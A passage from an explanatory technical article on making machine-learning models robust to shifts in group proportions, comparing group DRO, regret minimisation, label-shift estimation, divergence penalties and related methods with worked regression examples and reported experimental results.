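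Without convexity, there may be no right weights to find. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample with two data points and one parameter. The group DRO solution has a worst loss of 0.6, but any weighting of the two points leads to a setting with a worst loss of 1.0. Three candidate models with made-up losses show how this can happen:

| Model | Loss on point 1 | Loss on point 2 | Weighted loss (weight w on point 1) |
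|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 − w |
| B | 1 | 0 | w |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Group DRO picks C. Weighted training never does, because the smaller of w and 1 − w is at most 0.5, so A or B always has a lower weighted loss than C. If the losses were convex, a model halfway between A and B would have a loss of at most 0.5 on each point and would beat C on both objectives.

Some mixture may still make C a stationary point, where the gradient of the weighted loss is zero. But a stationary point need not be a minimum, so training with those weights could easily end up at a different point.

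### Groups with more noise

Critics of group DRO usually call it too conservative because it protects against mixtures that may never occur, such as a hospital region where every patient belongs to the minority. A developer who knows that the minority share will stay below half gives up performance on likely mixtures in exchange for protection that isn't needed.

A more serious problem arises when some groups are harder to predict than others. So far, the two groups in the regression had equally noisy outcomes. Suppose group 1 has extra noise with variance v, perhaps because its doctors record outcomes less carefully. No model can predict this noise. If we leave out the noise that both groups share, a model with intercept b has a loss of b² on group 0 and (1 − b)² + v on group 1.

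Group DRO makes the two losses equal where possible. Setting b² = (1 − b)² + v gives b = (1 + v)/2, for v ≤ 1. The least favourable share of group 1 is also (1 + v)/2.

| Extra noise in group 1 (v) | Least favourable share of group 1 | Loss, group 0 | Loss, group 1 | Part of group 1's loss that training can affect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
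| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

With v = 0.5, moving the intercept from 0.5 to 0.75 lowers group 1's loss by 0.19 and raises group 0's by 0.31. When v is 1 or more, group DRO fits group 1 perfectly and gives group 0 no weight. In the hospital example, where group 1 makes up 30% of the patients the model is used on, the average loss above noise is 0.25 under ERM, compared with 0.41 under group DRO when v = 0.5 and 0.70 when v = 1.

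In classification, the equivalent of noise is an input that doesn't determine its label, like a blurred photograph. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (Konti, Tschand and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical version, in which patients are grouped by which tests they have had. A group with few tests may have a high loss simply because its records contain little information about the outcome. Konti and colleagues prove that if two groups come from the same population and one has had extra tests, the lowest achievable loss for the group with extra tests is no higher than for the other, provided the model can ignore those tests. Group DRO can therefore give a lot of weight to patients whose predictions it can hardly improve.

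### Minimising regret instead

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) proposes comparing distributions by regret instead of loss, so that unavoidable noise cancels out. The method aims to minimize the model's highest regret across these distributions.

In the regression, the lowest achievable loss is 0 for group 0 (at b = 0) and v for group 1 (at b = 1). The regrets are therefore b² and (1 − b)², and the intercept that minimizes the larger regret stays at 0.5 however noisy group 1 is.

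As with group DRO, it is enough to look at each group separately. A single model can't do better on a mixture of groups than separate models that each specialise in one group, so its regret on the mixture is at most the weighted average of its group regrets, and therefore at most the highest of them.

Agarwal and Zhang illustrate the difference with an estimation problem. One distribution always produces 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its mean is 0.5. The developer must choose between the estimates 0.3 and 0.6, judged by squared error.

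| Estimate | Loss, first distribution | Loss, second distribution | Regret, first | Regret, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |

DRO gives 0.6, because the worst loss there is 0.26 instead of 0.29. This adds 0.21 to the loss on the first distribution and reduces the loss on the second by 0.03, even though almost all of the second's loss is noise. Minimising the worst regret gives 0.3.

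Regret can also mislead, as another of Agarwal and Zhang's examples shows. Let ε be a tiny positive number, and suppose three models have these losses:

| Model | Loss, first distribution | Loss, second distribution | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 + ε | 0.4 | 0.5 + ε |

Minimising regret selects model 2, whereas DRO would select model 3. Model 3 looks like a much better choice, since it is almost as good as model 2 on the first distribution and far better on the second. The problem is that regret on the first distribution is measured against model 1, a baseline that no acceptable model comes near. Agarwal and Zhang suggest that overfitting could create such a baseline in practice.

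I think the choice between loss and regret depends partly on what the developer wants to guarantee. Group DRO suits a developer who wants to limit the loss under any mixture of groups, because by definition it gives the lowest such limit. Regret is the better measure if the aim is to avoid neglecting any group, since a high loss alone doesn't show neglect.

Using regret takes more work, because the developer must first estimate the lowest achievable loss for each group. Konti and colleagues do this by cross-validation. For each group, they train several kinds of model on part of the group's data, select the best kind, and use its loss on data not used in the selection as the group's reference loss. Training then follows the group DRO algorithm, except that each group's weight grows with its loss minus its reference loss.

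Only the differences between the reference losses matter, since an error common to all groups cancels when the weights are rescaled. The references are less reliable for small groups. A reference that is too high hides loss that training could still remove, so Konti and colleagues lower each one by a margin for uncertainty. For a Swiss hospital with 123 patients, the margin cut the reference from 0.237 to 0.027, which largely undoes the correction for noise. They consider such unreliable references a likely reason for their method's weak results on that dataset when the hospitals shared no features.

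### Robustness without named groups

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. Other versions of DRO need no group labels because they let the opponent reweight individual examples, within some limit.

One such version minimises the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. At level α, CVaR is the average loss on the fraction α of examples with the highest losses. The opponent may multiply any example's weight by up to 1/α, and does best by putting all the weight on those examples. CVaR is therefore an upper bound on the average loss of any group that makes up at least a fraction α of the data, even if nobody has identified the group.

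Protecting a small group this way means focusing training on very few examples. Covering the waterbirds on land requires an α of about 1.2%, so training concentrates on the 56 photographs with the highest losses. Some of these may be waterbirds on land, but others may be blurred or mislabelled.

CVaR also has a convenient formula. It is the lowest value, over all thresholds β, of

β + (1/α) × average of max(0, loss − β)

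Training with this formula uses only the examples whose loss is above the threshold. The same formula can apply to groups, with each group's average loss in place of an example's loss. But Sagawa and colleagues point out that small batches then give biased gradients, because the average is taken inside the maximum. This is one reason they update group weights instead.

Another version uses a divergence ball, which contains every distribution Q within a chosen distance δ of the training distribution P. A common distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(Q/P) under Q. With this distance, the opponent's best weights grow exponentially with each example's loss.

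In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) found that these balls often provide no robustness in classification. Their first result is that ranking classifiers by their worst-case error rate within the ball gives the same order as ranking them by their ordinary error rate, as long as the worst-case error rate is below 100%.

Under CVaR, a classifier that gets 5% of examples wrong has an error of 25% on the worst 20%, and one that gets 10% wrong has an error of 50%. Every mistake counts equally, so worst-case error depends only on how many mistakes there are, not on which examples they fall on. A developer who picks settings by worst-case error therefore picks the ones with the lowest error on the training distribution.

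Hu and colleagues' second result covers the smoother losses used in training, such as cross-entropy. It assumes unlimited data and a model family that can represent any function. Under these assumptions, robust training with common classification losses has a solution that predicts the same labels as the best ordinary classifier for the training distribution.

Take an input whose label is positive 70% of the time. If the model gives "positive" a high probability, the negative examples have higher losses, so the opponent gives them more weight, which pulls the probability down toward 50%. At 50%, both labels have the same loss and the opponent weights each example equally, so the more numerous positive examples keep the probability above 50%. The model becomes less confident but still predicts "positive".

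The result is weaker when the data or the model family is limited. For models with a single output, Hu and colleagues showed that any solution of robust training is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which penalises large errors more heavily. The classifier can then differ from the ERM one, but mostly by being more sensitive to outliers. In regression, by contrast, the training loss is usually also the loss that matters in use, so lowering its worst case is useful.

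Hu and colleagues blame the opponent's freedom to reweight every example separately. Their remedy is to require all examples in a group to have the same weight, which brings back named groups. They still limit how far the group proportions can move from the training mixture. With one common choice of distance (the Pearson divergence) and a small enough δ, the worst-case loss is

average loss + √δ × standard deviation of the group losses

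where each group counts in proportion to its share of the training data. In the hospital example, ERM had losses of 0.01 and 0.81 on groups with shares of 90% and 10%. The average is 0.09 and the standard deviation 0.24, so δ = 0.5 gives a worst-case loss of about 0.26. The opponent reaches it by raising the minority's share from 10% to about 31%, far short of the 100% that group DRO allows.

Hu and colleagues tested linear classifiers in 12 comparisons, with groups defined by class or by subclass. The ball without groups had a higher ordinary error than ERM in all 12, and a higher worst-case error under changes in the group proportions in nine. The version with groups had the lowest worst-case error in 11. On a letter-recognition dataset grouped by class, for example, the worst-case error was 36.6% for ERM, 34.7% for the ball without groups and 22.5% for the version with groups, which raised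 ordinary error from 14.3% to 19.3%.

### When the weights collapse

Even with named groups, the exponential update can put nearly all the weight on one or two of them. In theory, this is correct if those groups have the highest loss at the best solution. In practice, the losses are computed on small batches, and a group may look hard because of a few odd examples or because the model has barely started to learn. The model then trains on very few examples and may forget what it has learned about the other groups.

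Johnny, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification*, describe this collapse as a danger of large step sizes on small datasets. Their smallest group, women with squamous cell lung cancer, had only five training scans. They add a penalty for group weights that move away from uniform. As printed, however, the penalty would not change the model, because it is added to the model's training loss but depends only on the group weights. It would not change the weights either, because the formula that updates them leaves it out. The results fit this reading, since the mean F1 score (which combines precision and recall) showed no clear trend as the penalty grew stronger. It was 0.804 without the penalty and 0.759, 0.787, 0.815 and 0.787 at increasing strengths.

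Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026), in *STaR-DRO*, change the update itself. They fine-tuned language models to label messages between patients and clinicians with nine communication codes, which also served as the groups. Their complaint about standard group DRO is that its weights are noisy and can become extreme, and that it always gives some weight to groups that aren't hard. STaR-DRO makes four changes:

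1. It keeps a running average of each group's loss, so that one unusual batch has little influence.
2. It divides these averages by the mean for the groups in the current batch, so that the weights respond to relative difficulty.
3. It replaces the exponential update with one that subtracts a common threshold and sets any weight below it to exactly zero.
4. It converts the weights into multipliers between 1 and a fixed maximum. A group whose weight is at or below the uniform share keeps a multiplier of 1.

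With nine groups, a maximum multiplier of 15 and the default settings, a group with 25% of the weight gets a multiplier of about 4.5. Easy groups still count as much as they do in ordinary training, even if their weight is zero. This minimum limits the damage from a bad set of weights, but STaR-DRO no longer minimises the worst-group loss as a result. It is a compromise between ERM and group DRO, and the convergence proof for group DRO doesn't apply to it.

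The third change doesn't prevent collapse by itself, because an update that can set weights to zero can concentrate them even faster. In Fodeh and colleagues' most aggressive setting, two groups received more than 94% of the weight. Their default gave two groups about 25% each and left some weight on the others. An overly cautious setting kept every weight between 9.3% and 11.3%, close to the uniform 11.1%. They recommend starting with small steps, using even smaller ones when there are more groups, and waiting until the second pass over the data before reweighting.

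On a language model with three billion parameters, standard group DRO lowered the F1 score for the codes by 2.1 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, while STaR-DRO raised it by 1.1. Removing the bounded multipliers from STaR-DRO put its score 0.6 points below that of ordinary fine-tuning, and removing the running average left the two roughly equal. The multipliers seem to matter most, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from not neglecting the easy groups.

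### What the guarantee covers

A low worst-group loss limits the loss on every mixture of the named groups, but not on a subgroup inside one of them. If 10% of a group's examples have a loss of 2 and the rest have a loss of 0.1, the group's average is 0.29, and group DRO may treat it as one of the easier groups. If the hard examples become more common in use, the loss can rise well above the original worst-group loss.

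Dividing the data into smaller groups extends the guarantee but raises the risk from noise. A small group of mostly ambiguous or mislabelled examples has a high loss that no model can reduce, and group DRO will concentrate weight on it. Hu and colleagues suggest grouping examples that are likely to become more or less common together, such as those collected at the same time and place.

The groups used in training don't have to be exactly right. Sagawa and colleagues repeated their CelebA experiment, replacing the attribute that matters, gender, with whether the person wears lipstick. They also added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses and smiling. Combined with hair colour, these gave 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used the correct groups and 37.8% under ERM with similar regularisation. But lipstick is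 a close stand-in for gender in photographs of celebrities, so this was a fairly easy test. If the substitute attribute were unrelated to the one that matters, group DRO could not use it to find the examples that need more weight.

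## When the target is wrong or only partly known

Developers usually know the target mixture only approximately. A hospital that expects 20% of its patients to belong to a minority group may find that the share is 10% or 40%. Importance weighting treats the forecast as exact, and group DRO does not use it. Several other methods use the forecast but allow for error in it.

### What a wrong forecast costs

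In the regression with two intercepts, we can calculate the loss from each choice. Suppose the developer forecasts a share of 0.2 for group 1, and let q be the true share.

| Training | p | Loss, group 0 | Loss, group 1 | Loss at q = 0.2 | Loss at q = 0.35 | Loss at q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted to the forecast | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Group DRO | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

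If the forecast is right, group DRO adds 0.09 to the average loss. In return, it cuts the minority group's loss from 0.64 to 0.25.

If the forecast is wrong and the minority group's true share is q, the weighted model has a loss of 0.04 + 0.6q, which stays below the robust model's 0.25 as long as q is below 0.35. This limit is halfway between the two training weights, 0.2 and 0.5, because regret in this setup is the squared distance between the training weight and the true share. The minority group could be 70% more common than forecast and the weighted model would still have the lower loss.

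A forecast also needs very little data to beat group DRO on average loss. If the developer estimates the share from a random sample of n patients, the expected regret is the variance of that estimate, q(1 − q)/n. At q = 0.2, a sample of two patients gives an expected regret of 0.08, already below group DRO's 0.09, and a sample of 100 gives 0.0016. But the sample has to come from the patients the model will serve. A thousand patients from the wrong region, or from before an epidemic, can give a precise but wrong estimate. Even a perfect forecast leaves the minority group with a loss of 0.64.

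The developer often knows a range for q. If q lies between 0.1 and 0.3, the uncertainty set can contain just those mixtures. For any p below 0.5, the loss rises with q, so the worst case is q = 0.3 and p = 0.3 gives the lowest worst-case loss. Minimising the worst-case regret instead gives the midpoint, p = 0.2.

| p | Loss at q = 0.1 | Loss at q = 0.3 | Highest regret in the range |
|---|---|---|---|
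| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 (group DRO) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

Both choices beat full group DRO everywhere in the range. The difference between them is small here, but a developer who uses the worst-loss criterion always plans for the end of the range where the loss is higher, even if they think the other end is just as likely.

### Where a forecast comes from

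Census figures are the easiest source, but they describe residents, and the people who reach a hospital or use an app may be a different mix. They also rarely include the label. If groups combine a label with an attribute, the developer needs the share of each combination, which can't be calculated from the separate totals. If 30% of patients belong to a minority and 5% of all patients have the disease, minority patients with the disease could make up anything from 0% to 5% of the total.

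Logs from a deployed system describe the right population, at least until that population changes. They contain inputs and sometimes attributes, but the correct labels may arrive months later or never. Logs can also undercount a group whose members stopped using the system because it served them badly.

Labelling a small random sample of inputs from actual use avoids most of these problems. When that is too slow or expensive, the developer can try to infer each group's share from unlabelled inputs.

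### Estimating class shares from a confusion matrix

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a pneumonia classifier trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. By January it flags 5% of patients. If pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray in both months, the classifier's error rates haven't changed, so the developer can infer the true rate from the 5%.

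Suppose the classifier flags 60% of patients with pneumonia and 0.04% of the others. (These made-up rates give 0.1% flagged in August.) If q is the true rate in January, then

0.05 = 0.6q + 0.0004(1 − q)

which gives q ≈ 0.083. The true rate is higher than the 5% flagged because the classifier misses 40% of cases.

With more classes there is one such equation per class. The share of examples the classifier assigns to class i is the sum, over all true classes j, of the probability of predicting i when the truth is j, multiplied by the share of j. These probabilities form the confusion matrix. The developer estimates the matrix from labelled examples held out from the training data, counts the predictions on unlabelled data from use, and solves the equations for the shares.

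This works under three assumptions:

1. The distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. This is called label shift, and it is subpopulation shift with the classes as groups.
2. Every class that occurs in use also occurs in training.
3. The confusion matrix is invertible, so that no two mixtures of classes produce the same predicted shares.

The classifier doesn't have to be accurate, but a poor one magnifies sampling error. In a week with 1,000 X-rays, the flagged share has a standard error of about 0.7 points. Solving the equation divides this by the difference between the two flagging rates, 0.6 − 0.0004, so the estimate of the true rate has a standard error of about 1.1 points. If the classifier flagged 60% of patients with the disease and 40% of those without it, the difference would be only 0.2, and any error in the flagged share would be multiplied by five.

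Lipton and colleagues proved a general version. With n labelled examples, m unlabelled ones and k classes, the squared error of the estimated importance weights is, with high probability, at most a constant times

(1/σ²) × (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m)

Here σ measures how close the confusion matrix is to being non-invertible, and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared true weights. The paper recommends collecting equal numbers of each class when the future mixture is unknown, because large weights increase the error.

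Their full procedure trains a classifier on half the labelled data, estimates the matrix on the other half and retrains with the resulting weights. If σ is too small, it leaves all weights at one. It also sets negative weights to zero, which can appear for classes that are rare in use. If the mixture changes only occasionally, they suggest first testing whether the predicted shares have changed, because an unnecessary correction can damage a good classifier.

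The estimate can be badly wrong if the inputs within a class change. If a new scanner had raised the false-alarm rate from 0.04% to 1%, and the model still flagged 5% of scans, the true pneumonia rate would be 6.8% instead of 8.3%.

Spurious correlations cause the same problem. The made-up Waterbirds classifier from the first section was right on 99% of landbirds on land but only 80% of landbirds on water. Suppose that in use every photograph has a water background, which changes the shares of the four groups, but waterbirds still make up 23% of the photographs, as they did in training. Estimating their share with the confusion matrix from the training mixture would give 39%, because the classifier mistakes many landbirds on water for waterbirds.

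The developer can partly check the label-shift assumption by reweighting the training inputs with the estimated weights and comparing them with the inputs from use. If the two differ by more than sampling error could explain, label shift is a poor description of the change.

### Correcting the predictions instead of the training

Once the developer has an estimate of the class shares, retraining may be unnecessary. By Bayes' rule, the corrected probability of each class is proportional to

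predicted probability × (target share / training share)

and the developer rescales the results to add up to one. An X-ray with a 10% probability of pneumonia in August has a probability of about 91% in January, when the disease is 83 times as common.

This means the developer doesn't have to choose a target before training. One model can serve several hospitals with different shares, and the developer can update the correction every week. The method requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that when the model gives examples a 70% probability of belonging to a class, about 70% of them do. Large networks are often overconfident, so developers usually recalibrate them on held-out data first.

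The training share in the formula can also be wrong. *Prior2Posterior* (2024), a study of datasets with many rare classes, points out that a model with limited capacity doesn't learn the training probabilities exactly. It recommends dividing by the class shares implied by the model's own predictions instead of those counted in the training data.

The same correction gives another way to estimate the target shares:

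1. Start with the training shares as the estimate.
2. Correct the model's probabilities on every unlabelled example, using the current estimate.
3. Average the corrected probabilities to get a new estimate, and repeat from step 2 until it stops changing.

If the classifier's probabilities are exact, this method finds the class shares that make the unlabelled inputs most likely. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) compared it with the confusion-matrix method on simulated data and two sets of small images. The likelihood method's squared error was two to ten times lower, depending on the size of the shift. The confusion matrix records only which class the classifier chose, whereas the likelihood method also uses how confident the classifier was. When Garg and colleagues gave the likelihood method only the information in the confusion matrix, its advantage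 disappeared.

The likelihood method depends more on calibration, though. Suppose a classifier trained on two equally common classes is right 80% of the time but always reports 90% confidence. If positives make up 80% of the examples it is later used on, the method's estimate of that share converges to 72.5%. If the classifier reported 80% confidence, the estimate would converge to the correct 80%. Garg and colleagues split the error into a part that shrinks as the unlabelled sample grows and a part due to miscalibration, which more unlabelled data cannot remove.

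### Extending the correction to groups

*Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) handles spurious correlations by treating each combination of class and attribute as a separate class. On Waterbirds, the network predicts four probabilities instead of two. The developer estimates the four target shares from unlabelled photographs, uses them to correct the four probabilities, and adds up the two for waterbirds. The more informative the background is in the target mixture, the more it then affects the prediction.

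Sun and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays, training models to predict fluid around the lungs from data where the condition was strongly correlated with the patient's sex. They then tested the models on 21 mixtures with different correlations. ERM got steadily worse as the mixture moved away from the training data. Models trained to ignore sex performed about equally well on all mixtures. The corrected model did better than the models that ignored sex, except where sex and the disease were unrelated, because sex then carries no information about the disease. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that some applications forbid using an attribute like sex as evidence, even if it improves accuracy.

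Results on the standard benchmarks were less consistent. Correction made little difference on CelebA and MultiNLI, whose test mixtures are close to their training mixtures. On Waterbirds, where the rare groups are much more common in the test set than in training, average test accuracy with correction was 95.2%, compared with 93.2% for ERM. On CivilComments, it was 85.0%, compared with 88.0% for ERM. The largest group is even more common in the CivilComments test set than in training, and Sun and colleagues think ERM benefited from learning features suited to that group. Their own network was trained toward a balanced mixture, and correcting its outputs afterwards could not change its features.

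Unlabelled data can reveal the group shares only if the inputs differ between groups. In the regression with two intercepts they don't, so no number of unlabelled records would reveal q. If the developer learns q in some other way, correction after training still works. The developer fits a separate intercept for each group, 0 and 1, and averages them using the current shares. This gives an intercept of q, as retraining with importance weights would.

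### A penalty that connects the two objectives

Correction after training still relies on a single estimate of the target. To allow for error in that estimate, the developer can let the opponent choose any mixture but charge a price for moving away from the forecast. Let t₁, …, tₘ be the forecast shares. The developer looks for the model that minimises

max over mixtures w of [ Σ wᵢRᵢ − λ Σ wᵢ log(wᵢ/tᵢ) ]

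The second sum is the KL divergence of w from the forecast, and λ is its price.

At the opponent's best mixture, moving a little weight from one group to another gains nothing. The derivative with respect to each weight must therefore equal the same constant c:

Rᵢ − λ log(wᵢ/tᵢ) − λ = c

Solving for wᵢ and rescaling so that the weights add up to one gives

wᵢ = tᵢ exp(Rᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ tⱼ exp(Rⱼ/λ)

When λ is very large, all the exponentials are close to one and the weights approach the forecast shares, which is importance weighting. When λ is close to zero, the group with the highest loss gets almost all the weight, which is group DRO. A group with a forecast share of zero never gets any weight, so the forecast has to include every group that needs protection.

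In the regression, the best intercept equals the weight on group 1, so the solution is the value of p that the formula returns unchanged. With a forecast of 0.2, the results are:

| λ | p | Loss, group 0 | Loss, group 1 | Loss at q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.160 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.160 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.166 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.201 |
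| 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.232 |
| near zero | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.250 |

A little protection, at λ = 1, lowers the minority group's loss by 0.12 and raises the average loss on the forecast mixture by only 0.006. This increase grows with the square of the distance from the forecast, so each further step adds more to the average loss than the last.

The penalty is closely related to a limit on how far the mixture can move, such as the one Hu and colleagues placed around the training mixture. In the regression, setting λ ≈ 0.74 gives p = 0.3, which produces the same model as guarding against every share between 0.1 and 0.3.

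A suitable λ depends on the scale of the losses, so a value that works on one dataset may have almost no effect on another. At λ = 1, a difference of 0.1 between two groups' losses changes their relative weight by about 10%, and a difference of 3 changes it twentyfold.

### Penalties with a uniform reference

Two applications from 2026 use equal shares for every group as the reference. Khan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ for Speech Representation Learning*, trained a speech model to predict discrete codes for masked stretches of audio. Four random codebooks defined four versions of this task, which served as the groups. All four versions used the same recordings, so the groups were not subsets of the data.

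At one point in training, the four losses were 3.41, 3.48, 3.42 and 3.58, and the weights were 23%, 25%, 24% and 28%. The formula gives the same weights with λ = 1. In a separate run without the penalty, one codebook had all the weight even though its loss was only 0.04 above the next highest.

After fine-tuning on each of five languages, the average word error rates were:

| Weighting of the codebooks | Word error rate |
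|---|---|
| Equal weights | 8.9% |
| No penalty (λ = 0) | 9.1% |
| λ = 0.5 | 8.6% |
| λ = 1 | 8.4% |
| λ = 1.5 | 8.6% |

Intermediate penalties therefore did better than either extreme. This is encouraging evidence that the penalty can stabilise training, but it doesn't show much about how well the penalty works when forecasts are uncertain, because no codebook is used more often than another.

The other application is to chest scans, by Johnny and colleagues. Besides lung cancer, they tested COVID-19 detection at four hospitals, where the mean F1 score was 0.817 without a penalty and 0.824, 0.726 and 0.835 with penalties of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. They attribute the drop at 0.3 to the weights collapsing toward ERM, but then the penalty of 0.5 should have done at least as much harm. Variation between runs is a more likely explanation, since the penalty as printed has no effect on the model.

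They also describe a very large penalty as equivalent to ERM. With a uniform reference, such a penalty produces balanced weighting, where every group has equal weight, and this matches ERM only if the groups are equally large. In their cancer data, women with squamous cell carcinoma supplied five of the 734 training scans, so equal weights for the eight groups would give each of these scans about 18 times the weight it has under ERM. A developer who wants a range from ERM to group DRO should use the training shares as the reference.

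### Choosing an acceptable loss instead

It is hard to say what λ should be, because few developers have a view about the price of divergence. Robust satisficing asks for an acceptable loss instead. The developer chooses a reference mixture t and a loss τ that would be tolerable on it. The method then minimises the model's fragility, which is the smallest κ such that, for every mixture q,

loss on q ≤ τ + κ × (KL divergence of q from t)

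A low κ means that performance deteriorates slowly as the mixture moves away from the reference.

*Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin, 2026) shows that the worst mixture here has shares proportional to tᵢ exp(Rᵢ/κ). This is the formula for the penalty with κ in place of λ, except that κ now follows from τ. In the regression with a reference of 0.2, the lowest achievable loss is 0.160. A developer who accepts a loss of τ = 0.183 gets κ = 1 and the model with p = 0.28. If the true share is 0.3, the guarantee limits the loss to 0.211, and the actual loss is 0.210.

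Cetinkaya and colleagues used the method to combine the predictions of eight language models. They didn't fine-tune the models and only chose how much weight each received. On CivilComments, the results were:

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.1% | 56.8% |
| Group DRO | 70.6% | 57.7% |
| Robust satisficing | 72.1% | 59.7% |

These figures are not comparable with other results on CivilComments because the worst group here is the lowest-scoring of eight identities, which are not split by label. The method also never used the identities, since the mixtures in its objective were of the two classes, toxic and non-toxic, with the training shares as the reference.

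The advantage over group DRO may not come from the objective alone. Robust satisficing minimised squared error on the predicted probabilities, while ERM and group DRO minimised cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes much more heavily. Cetinkaya and colleagues also chose τ separately for each dataset but used fixed settings for the other methods. Phi-4, one of the eight models, had the same accuracy on the worst identity as the whole combination (59.7%).

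Their experiment on film reviews with five levels of sentiment shows more clearly how much accuracy the robust methods lose when there is no shift. When the test mixture matched the training mixture, accuracy was 48.0% for robust satisficing, 50.0% for group DRO and 52.9% for ERM. When every test review came from the hardest class, the order reversed, and robust satisficing scored 36.3%, group DRO 32.5% and ERM 28.3%. Robust satisficing overtook ERM once the shift moved a little under half of the test data to the hardest class. They had deliberately set τ close to the highest workable value, which favours performance under severe shifts, so a developer who expects milder ones could choose a lower τ.

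### When the inputs change as well

So far, only the group shares have been uncertain. The inputs a model receives in use may also differ from those of every training group. *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer who has labelled data from several sources, such as hospitals, and many unlabelled inputs from the place of use. Its method, conditional group DRO, was first published in July 2025.

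Standard group DRO guards against every mixture of the sources' complete distributions, including mixtures with inputs that never occur at the new hospital. Conditional group DRO fixes the input distribution to the one observed at the new hospital, so only the relation between inputs and outcomes remains uncertain. It guards against every mixture of the relations found in the sources. Each source's loss then estimates the loss the model would have at the new hospital if outcomes there depended on inputs as they do in that source.

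Nobody observes those outcomes, so Guo and colleagues estimate the loss in two ways and combine them. They predict the outcomes with a model fitted to the source data, then correct the prediction errors by giving more weight to source patients who resemble the target patients. This limits the effect of moderate errors in either estimate.

In a simulation with two sources, the first source's share of the training data ranged from 10% to 90%. Conditional group DRO had the lowest worst-case loss throughout. Group DRO's loss was also stable but higher, while ERM's depended strongly on the mixture. Conditional group DRO's lead is unsurprising because it minimises the loss that was measured. Conditional group DRO and group DRO are identical if all sources have the same input distribution as the target.

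The method doesn't work for groups defined by the label. Every example in the group "waterbirds on land" has the same label, so the group contains no relation between inputs and labels to learn. The guarantee also doesn't cover every subpopulation shift. If one hospital treats mostly old patients and another mostly young ones, a region combining their populations will resemble the first hospital for old patients and the second for young ones. The opponent can't represent this case because it has to use the same mixture of the two hospitals at every age.

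In *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025) guard against changes within groups without using any data from the target. They surround each group's training data with a Wasserstein ball, a set of distributions that the opponent can reach by moving examples a limited average distance, for instance by slightly changing a person's recorded age or education.

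In practice, the algorithm replaces the limit with a penalty. For each training example, it searches for a nearby point that maximises the loss minus γ times the distance moved. It computes the group losses at these altered points, updates the group weights as in group DRO, and updates the model. A larger γ keeps the points closer to the original data, which makes the method more like group DRO.

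They tested it on census records of 47,621 adults, predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The six groups were combinations of race and income. Each education level appeared equally often in the training data but at its natural frequency in the test data.

| Method | Mean group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 54.7% | 8.2% |
| Group DRO | 69.5% | 56.1% |
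| Group DRO with uncertainty inside groups | 71.5% | 61.3% |

The gain of about five points over group DRO is similar to the variation between the ten runs, which had a standard deviation of 3.9 points for group DRO and 6.1 for the new method. The choice of γ mattered little, since worst-group accuracy stayed above 58% for every value tried. The best value was the smallest, 0.0001, which barely penalizes moving an example. The number and size of the search steps probably limited how far examples moved more than the penalty did.

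### What each method needs to know

All these methods need group or class labels on the training data. They differ in what information about the target the developer must supply and in what must stay the same between training and use.

| Method | Information about the target | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | the share of each group, before training | the data within each group |
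| Correction after training | the share of each group, or unlabelled inputs to estimate it, at the time of use | the data within each group |
| Divergence penalty | forecast shares and a price λ for departing from them | the data within each group |
| Robust satisficing | reference shares and an acceptable loss τ | the data within each group |
| Conditional group DRO | many unlabelled inputs | the outcome for a given input follows some fixed mixture of the sources |
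| Group DRO | none | the data within each group |
| Group DRO with uncertainty inside groups | no shares, but a price γ for changes to the data | the data within each group, up to small changes |

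## Why weights can lose their effect in large networks

The earlier examples used models too simple to fit every group at once, so changing the weights changed the model. A large network can often fit every group in its training data. When Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned networks with ERM at standard settings, training accuracy reached at least 99.9% in every group of Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI.

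If a network has zero loss on every training example, every weighted average of the losses is zero, and so is the highest group loss. Losses can't be negative, so this network is optimal for ERM, for importance weighting with any target and for group DRO.

A large network may fit its training data and still do badly on new data. On CelebA, the ERM network correctly classified 99.9% of the worst group's training photographs but only 41.1% of its test photographs. The group DRO network also classified 41.1% of that group's test photographs correctly.

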